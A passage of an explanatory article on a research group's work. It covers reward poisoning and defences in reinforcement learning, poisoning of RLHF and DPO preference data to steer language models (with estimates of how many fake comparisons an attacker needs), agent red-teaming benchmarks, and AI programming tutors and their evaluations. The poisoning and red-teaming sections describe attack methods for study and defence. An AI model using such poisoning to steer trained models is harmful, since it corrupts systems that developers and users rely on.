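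Their method, ExpRD, picks the states greedily, much as STRICT picks pictures. Under some technical assumptions, its choice scores at least $1-e^{-c}$ times as high as the best possible one, where $c$ depends on the task. That is about 63% if $c$ is 1 but only 10% if $c$ is 0.1, so the guarantee may be weak in practice. Devidze and colleagues report that the method produced effective rewards in two navigation tasks, and they extend it to larger tasks by grouping states.

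They want few rewards partly to defend against poisoning, since a person can check a handful of rewards more easily than thousands, and partly because the learner may be a person, for example in an educational game. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a teacher who redesigns the rewards in every round to suit the learner's current policy, which is similar to checking what a student now believes before choosing the next example.

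### Agents that distrust their rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that sees only the poisoned rewards but has to do well under the true ones. They assume that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, since the agent's task would be hopeless if the attacker could have done anything. Such a minimal attack leaves a recognizable pattern. The attacker stops as soon as the target policy is ahead of every alternative by $\epsilon$, so the alternatives that the attacker had to push down end up exactly $\epsilon$ behind it.

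In the two-action example, the agent sees rewards of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B. If it knows that the attacker uses a margin of 0.1, it can infer that the true rewards are 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, where x is zero or more. Taking B more than half of the time could lose a lot, because x might be very large. Taking each action half of the time earns 0.5 whatever x is, and favouring A would slightly lower the guaranteed reward. The defence is therefore to choose between A and B at random with equal probability. With true rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, this earns 0.5, compared with 0 for an agent without a defence and 1 for an agent that has not been attacked.

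Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended agent always earns at least as much under the true rewards as it seems to earn under the poisoned ones. They also compare its losses with an undefended agent's. When actions don't affect the next state, as in the example, the defence roughly halves the loss. But this comparison requires a condition on the environment, and where it fails, the defended agent does worse than the undefended one for some true rewards.

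The defence also lowers the agent's reward when there is no attack. If B really is better than A by 0.1, an agent that chooses at random loses an average of 0.05 per step. The agent can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to guess the largest margin that an attacker might use. The agent may treat genuine rewards as poisoned if the guess is too high, and the defence has no effect if it is too low. An agent that expects a margin of at most 0.2 would fall for an attack with a margin of 0.3, although this attack has to change each reward by more (0.65). Banihashem and colleagues leave to future work how an attacker and a defender would choose if both reasoned this way.

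In a four-state simulation, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target −0.42 and the defence 0.03, so the defence recovered just over half of the loss. (The paper's caption seems to swap the target's scores under the true and the poisoned rewards.) The defence also helped in environments with nine and 18 states, as long as the guessed margin was high enough. It was more fragile when random noise changed the rewards after the attack, because some alternatives were then no longer exactly $\epsilon$ behind. Allowing for small deviations helped, but it can also flag actions that the attacker never touched.

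### Corrupted preferences and language models

Language models often learn from people's preferences instead of from given rewards. In RLHF, developers collect judgements about which of two outputs is better, fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to score well on it. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to favour the preferred outputs. With either method, someone who adds fake comparisons to the data can influence the trained model.

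Other researchers had already shown in experiments that such attacks can work. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), Nika, Nöther, Singla, Radanovic and colleagues study how many fake comparisons an attacker needs to bring the model close to a target policy. For the simplest form of RLHF, they reuse the result that a policy only has to beat its neighbours. The attacker needs enough fake comparisons to push the reward model into the region where the target policy beats its neighbours, and needs none if the honest data already favour the target.

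For DPO without any honest data, the number is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\,\|\theta_\dagger-\theta_\mu\|^2$$

if one ignores the small error that the attacker tolerates. Here $\theta_\mu$ holds the parameters of the reference model that training starts from, $\theta_\dagger$ holds those of the attacker's target, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the reference. With $\lambda=1$ and a distance of 10, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons. Doubling the distance quadruples this.

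Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference model, but the support for this is limited. Without honest data, the number of fake comparisons that is enough to poison RLHF also grows with the square of the distance. If both methods describe outputs by the same features, the ratio between the lower bound for DPO and that number doesn't depend on the distance. With honest data the ratio does grow, but each honest comparison lowers the DPO bound by one. In the example, the bound would reach zero at 360 honest comparisons, and a real dataset could easily be larger. Nika and colleagues answer that in practice the target is often very different from the reference model, which would keep the bound above zero.

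It is also unclear how far any of this applies to large models. The analysis assumes that rewards are a linear function of known features, and that the attacker knows everything about the learner and can find a pair of outputs with any desired difference in features. Nika and colleagues say they don't know whether the attacks are feasible for more general models. The earlier papers have similar limits. Rakhsha and colleagues leave large environments and attackers with less knowledge to future work. Banihashem and colleagues say their defence covers only problems small enough to list every state, while larger ones usually require approximation.

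The guarantee that an attacker can teach any policy may not hold in larger problems, because it relies on the attacker's freedom to set the reward for every state and action separately. If the rewards have to be a linear function of a few features, the attacker has fewer numbers to adjust, and some target policies may be impossible to teach. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), which cites several of Singla's papers, examines this question for environments with such a linear structure.

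The 2020 paper nevertheless calls its attacks a significant security threat to RL agents in practice. Its simulations, with four and nine states, are too small to support that claim, but the attacks don't depend on the agent's algorithm, which is a reason to take the threat seriously. Singla doesn't seem to have commented publicly on AI risk or governance, so the available evidence is in the technical papers.

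Radanovic has also worked on the safety of agentic systems, in which language models carry out tasks by taking actions. He co-wrote *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), which introduces BAD-ACTS, a dataset and benchmark for testing how well such systems resist adversaries who try to make them do harm. He also co-wrote *MaMa* (2026), which describes a way to design safer systems automatically, using an AI agent called the Meta-Adversary to search for attacks that would make a system carry out malicious actions. Radanovic and his co-authors report that the resulting systems are significantly safer than those designed with existing methods. They consider the risk of misuse small because the Meta-Adversary needs much more influence over the system than the attackers in earlier work.

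## What has the group built and tested for people learning to program?

In the TOPS project, Singla applies the idea of a learner as an RL agent to people. The project began in April 2022 with a European Research Council grant of 1.5 million euros over five years. It aims to give automated help to people learning to solve open-ended problems, according to *Machine-assisted teaching for problem-solving skills*, its page in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. A programming exercise is open-ended because it has many solutions, some better than others, and no set way of finding one. Long division, by contrast, has a fixed procedure, so a program can easily find the step where a pupil went wrong. Human tutors can help with open-ended problems, but they are scarce, and individual help from a person is "rather a privilege", according to the project description.

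In the project's model, an automated teacher helps the agent master a task. For example, the state could be a student's unfinished program, an action could be adding a line, and the reward could come when the program works.

CORDIS's *Machine-Assisted Teaching for Open-Ended Problem Solving*, the project's first progress report, covers work up to September 2024. It lists methods for creating exercises, choosing the next exercise, writing hints and simulating learners. It also presents the group's work on explicable rewards as a way to give students grade points while they are still solving a task, much like partial credit. But it doesn't mention any students who received such points, so at that stage this use was possible but untested.

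### New exercises from old ones

The group had started on the first of these problems before the grant. In block-based programming, students snap together visual blocks instead of typing code. The Classic Maze from Hour of Code, a popular set of exercises, has 20 puzzles in which students use blocks to steer a character to a goal. A student who gets stuck and receives help has no similar puzzle to practise on afterwards. In *Synthesizing Tasks for Block-based Programming*, Ahmed, Christakis and colleagues (2020), including Singla, describe an algorithm that takes a puzzle and its solution and makes new puzzles that look different but need the same idea. They suggest that teachers could set these as homework, and that students could ask for one after failing a task.

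Moving the start or the goal of a maze by a cell or two, the obvious way to vary it, can call for a completely different program. When Ahmed and colleagues altered one puzzle in 20 such ways, 14 of the results were very different in structure from the original.

Their algorithm therefore changes the solution first. In one puzzle, the solution is to repeat two steps until the character reaches the goal: move forward, then turn left if there is a path to the left. The algorithm keeps the structure, a loop with a condition inside it, and replaces the actions and the condition with blanks. It then fills the blanks according to rules. It may add up to two actions, and it may change "path to the left" to "path to the right" if the first turn after the condition is also to the right. It may not include pointless sequences, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. For this puzzle there are 2,997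 programs of acceptable size, and a solver took 0.8 seconds to find the 66 that obey all the rules.

The algorithm then builds a maze for each new program. It runs the program on a grid whose cells are still undecided. When the program checks for a path to the right, the algorithm picks an answer and marks the cell as free or blocked to match. Each series of answers gives a different maze. There are too many to try them all, so the algorithm uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many series and spends more time on the promising ones. It looks for mazes that use every part of the program, look unlike the original and have no shortcut. Generating each maze took about one to six minutes.

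The algorithm made about 18,000 new puzzles from ten originals. Ahmed and colleagues checked 100 per original by hand. For each original, at least 80% of the sample could be solved only with the intended structure. The results were worse for solution length. For one of the harder mazes, 93% of the new puzzles could be solved with fewer blocks than the number allowed.

They also recruited 741 people on Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw a puzzle with its solution, then tried to solve a second puzzle and rated how different the two puzzles looked, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

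| Second puzzle | Participants | Solved it | Average difference in looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same puzzle again | 96 | 94% | 1.07 |
| Designed by an expert | 170 | 90% | 2.90 |
| Original maze altered directly | 278 | 68% | 2.17 |
| Made by the algorithm | 197 | 89% | 2.63 |

People solved the algorithm's puzzles about as often as the expert's, which is a good result for a method that needs no expert. But the participants were not schoolchildren, and all of them had just seen a worked solution. The experiment therefore compares sources of practice puzzles and can't show whether the practice teaches anything. Ahmed and colleagues call it a proof of concept. *Synthesizing a Progression of Subtasks for Block-Based Visual Programming Tasks* (2023) addresses a related problem, how to split a hard puzzle into a series of easier ones.

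### Language models as tutors

Block puzzles have a small vocabulary, which makes this kind of search possible. Python programs are harder to handle that way, and in 2023 the group turned to language models. In *Generative AI for Programming Education*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5), GPT-4 and two human tutors. They used 25 faulty programs that people had submitted for five beginners' problems on a public website. The models and tutors did six jobs that an AI might do as a student's tutor, a teacher's assistant or a fellow student. These are the percentages of satisfactory results:

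| Job | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Human tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 68 | 88 | 100 |
| Write a hint | 18 | 66 | 92 |
| Give the same marks as the rater | 10 | 16 | 52 |
| Complete a half-written program | 38 | 64 | 82 |
| Explain part of a program | 72 | 84 | 92 |
| Make a simpler exercise with the same bug | 10 | 22 | 74 |

A hint had to be correct, useful and clear without giving away the fix, and the explanation behind it also had to be correct. The two tutors did the rating as well, though neither rated their own work. The 52% for grading means the tutors gave a program identical marks only about half of the time. Their totals differed from each other by an average of 9 points out of 100, while GPT-4's differed from theirs by an average of 23.5.

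These models are long out of date, and each gave only one answer per program. The results are now useful mainly for understanding what the group did next. If a third of GPT-4's hints were bad, a teacher could hardly show them to beginners unchecked.

*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, by Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023), adds a check in which a second model plays the student. First, the system runs the student's program to find a test it fails, and asks GPT-4 for ten repaired versions. It keeps the working version closest to the student's program. GPT-4 then uses the failed test and the repair to write a full explanation and a one-sentence hint. In one example, a student had to analyse data on children with at least one dose of a vaccine, but selected those with exactly one. The explanation identified the faulty condition and gave its replacement, while the hint was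 only to check the conditions, especially the number of doses.

GPT-3.5 then tries to repair the student's program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. The explanation passes if GPT-3.5 succeeds at least as often with it as without it, and either succeeds at least five times with it or improves its success rate by at least 25 percentage points. For example, if GPT-3.5 succeeds once without the explanation, it must succeed at least four times with it. After three failed rounds the student gets no hint, and a human tutor could take over.

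On three sets of student programs, about 95% to 98% of the hints that passed the check were good, and the system gave a hint for 73% to 88% of programs. For GPT-4 alone, 66% to 85% of hints were good, and for the human tutors, about 92%. Much of the improvement came from the failed test and the repair, which raised GPT-4's share to between 82% and 93% before any checking. The system's small lead over the tutors doesn't mean much, because each set had 30 programs or fewer and the tutors had to write a hint for every program, including those for which the system gave none.

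The system deliberately uses a weak model as the student. When GPT-4 served as the student, more bad hints passed the check, probably because a strong model can often repair a program even when the explanation is poor. A bigger limitation is that the check uses the full explanation, while the real student sees only the hint. Passing the check is therefore good evidence that the system has found the right bug, but weaker evidence that the hint will help a beginner.

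### Exercises for large courses

In the 2023 comparison, GPT-4 had done poorly at making debugging exercises. *BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024) addresses this, again by generating candidates and checking them. A language model writes ten faulty programs for a problem, each with a corrected version. The tool runs both versions through a set of tests and keeps the pair only if the corrected one passes every test and the faulty one fails at least one. A little over half of the pairs passed this check.

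The student then has to find an input that exposes the bug and predict both the faulty output and the correct one. In one exercise, a program that should add up the positive numbers in a list adds up the negative ones, so for the list 1, −2, 3 it returns −2 instead of 4.

In a beginners' course at the University of Auckland, 741 students each got one of these exercises for each of three problems. Each exercise was chosen at random from ten for that problem, five made by models and five by an instructor. Students did slightly better on the instructor's, but none of the differences was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.065). This doesn't prove that the two kinds are equally hard. Pădurean and colleagues had also picked good exercises in advance, so a student who uses the tool live may get worse ones.

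*Prompt Programming* (Pădurean, Denny and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that teaches people to program by instructing a language model. Students see example inputs and outputs, and have to get the model to write code that turns the inputs into the outputs. They can continue the conversation and decide when to run the code. In a course with 1,031 students, 96% or 97% of participants succeeded in each of three weekly labs. The hardest lab required several functions that work together, and over a quarter of the students who solved a problem in that lab needed more than five messages.

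Students ran correct code more often than faulty code. Pădurean and colleagues take this as a sign of critical judgement, which is plausible because the pattern held in all three labs. But the high success rates are hard to interpret because the model writes the code. They show that students could describe what they wanted, but not whether they could have written or understood the program. Students said they understood their own code better than the model's, and most thought harder problems call for an equal mix of prompting and editing code by hand. In a later study with six problems, *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (2026), the platform still did not let students edit the code.

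The platform is public at promptprogram.org. According to MPI-SWS, it launched in April 2025, a month after blocksandpython.org, which teaches Python at school level.

### What happens when students get hints

*Hints Help Finding and Fixing Bugs Differently* (Rawal, Pădurean and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on hints with 753 crowd workers, most of whom had little programming experience. Participants saw a faulty program, either written in Python or described in plain English. They got no hint, a pair of test cases, a description of the underlying problem, or the exact fix. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what the program did, where the bug was and how to fix it. People wrote all the hints, so the experiment did not test AI-generated ones.

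Guessing would give 31% correct answers. Among people who had understood the task and got no hint, accuracy was about 42% with Python and 55% with plain English. With Python, hints raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for people who had understood the task and by 10 for those who had misunderstood it. Both effects were only just statistically significant. With plain English, hints produced no significant gain overall. The exact fix helped most for people who had understood the Python task, which is unsurprising because one of the questions asks for the fix.

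Two studies looked at how students used hints in an online introduction to data science at the University of Michigan. The first, *Plan More, Debug Less* (Phung, Choi and colleagues, 2025), let 102 students choose between AI hints for planning a solution, debugging, and improving a finished program, with up to five hints per question. Students asked for 411 debugging hints, 258 planning hints and 56 improvement hints. They rated planning hints more highly than debugging hints. After a planning hint, they took a median of 14 minutes before their next step, about twice as long as after a debugging hint.

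Students who asked for a planning hint were also more likely to solve the question than students who asked for none. But, as Phung and colleagues acknowledge, students chose the hints themselves, and those who plan well may both ask for planning hints and get better results. Average grades in the course were above 92%, which left little room to detect an effect.

In the second study, *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2025), students who marked an AI hint as unhelpful could send the question to an instructor, anonymously and with a note about the difficulty. One instructor answered all of these requests. The paper won one of nine best paper awards among 174 accepted papers at SIGCSE TS 2026, a conference on computer science education.

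Of the 82 students, 71 asked for at least one AI hint. They received 673 hints and rated 146 of them (22%) unhelpful. Nine students sent 16 questions to the instructor, so about 89% of the unhelpful hints were not followed up this way. Waiting time is a likely reason. An AI hint took about 20 seconds, while the instructor's reply took 13.5 hours on average, including only about 18 minutes after the instructor opened the request. Students kept working on their code in all 16 cases, but they solved the problem before the reply arrived in only four of them.

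The instructor's replies were often no better than the hints. One of the paper's co-authors, an experienced Python teacher, apparently judged them alone and rated seven of the 16 as high quality. The others were wrong, unclear, beside the point or not informative enough. Of the seven questions that followed an incorrect AI hint, only one got a good reply. Phung and colleagues had expected instructors to be more careful than the teaching assistants in an earlier study, who had overlooked errors in AI drafts, because the instructors would know that the AI's hint had failed.

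The 44% success rate is based on only 16 replies from one instructor, so it is weak evidence about instructors in general. The cases were also unusually hard, since the students had already tried the AI. The system didn't ask students to rate the replies, so they may have found some more useful than the judge did. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI help is safe as long as a person is available. The hints came from GPT-4o. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the questions left for the instructor might then be even harder.

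### Do students learn more?

None of these studies measured learning with a later test that students took without help. This is the main objection to the group's evidence, because a student can follow a good hint, finish the exercise and be no better at the next one. The 2023 studies measured the quality of hints, and the *BugSpotter* trial compared the difficulty of exercises. Rawal and colleagues measured accuracy on the same bug the hint was about. *Plan More, Debug Less* came closest, using results from graded assignments, but students had the hints while working on them and could submit several times.

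Singla's 2014 experiments with crowd workers were stricter because the workers had to label new pictures without feedback after the lesson. Researchers could test hints in the same way, by giving half of a class access to them and later testing everyone without them. Phung and colleagues list delayed tests as future work.

Randomised trials of other AI tutors suggest that the effect on learning could be positive or negative. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the learning site Khan Academy produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students seldom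 used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

None of these trials tested the group's tools. The university result is probably the most relevant, since the group's own classroom studies were also in higher education. In Michigan, 87% of students asked for hints in the second study, so low use was not a problem there as it was in Tennessee. The group also limits the number of hints, instructs the model not to reveal solutions and encourages students to describe their difficulty first. These are sensible precautions against students relying on the AI too much, but the studies didn't compare students with and without these precautions.

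*Plan More, Debug Less* reports a result similar to the one from Sierra Leone. Its stronger students asked for more hints, and only they did significantly better when they used them. If hints do help stronger students most, they could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students, which would work against the "cost-effective and inclusive education" that CORDIS says the project serves.

### Creative work with AI

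In 2026 the group began to teach and organise events on tasks even more open-ended than programming. MPI-SWS lists two events called Human-AI Co-Creativity, a workshop at ICML and a tutorial at IJCAI, two large AI conferences. Someone who writes a story with an AI may not know what they are aiming for until the story is finished, so the group will probably need a different way to define success.
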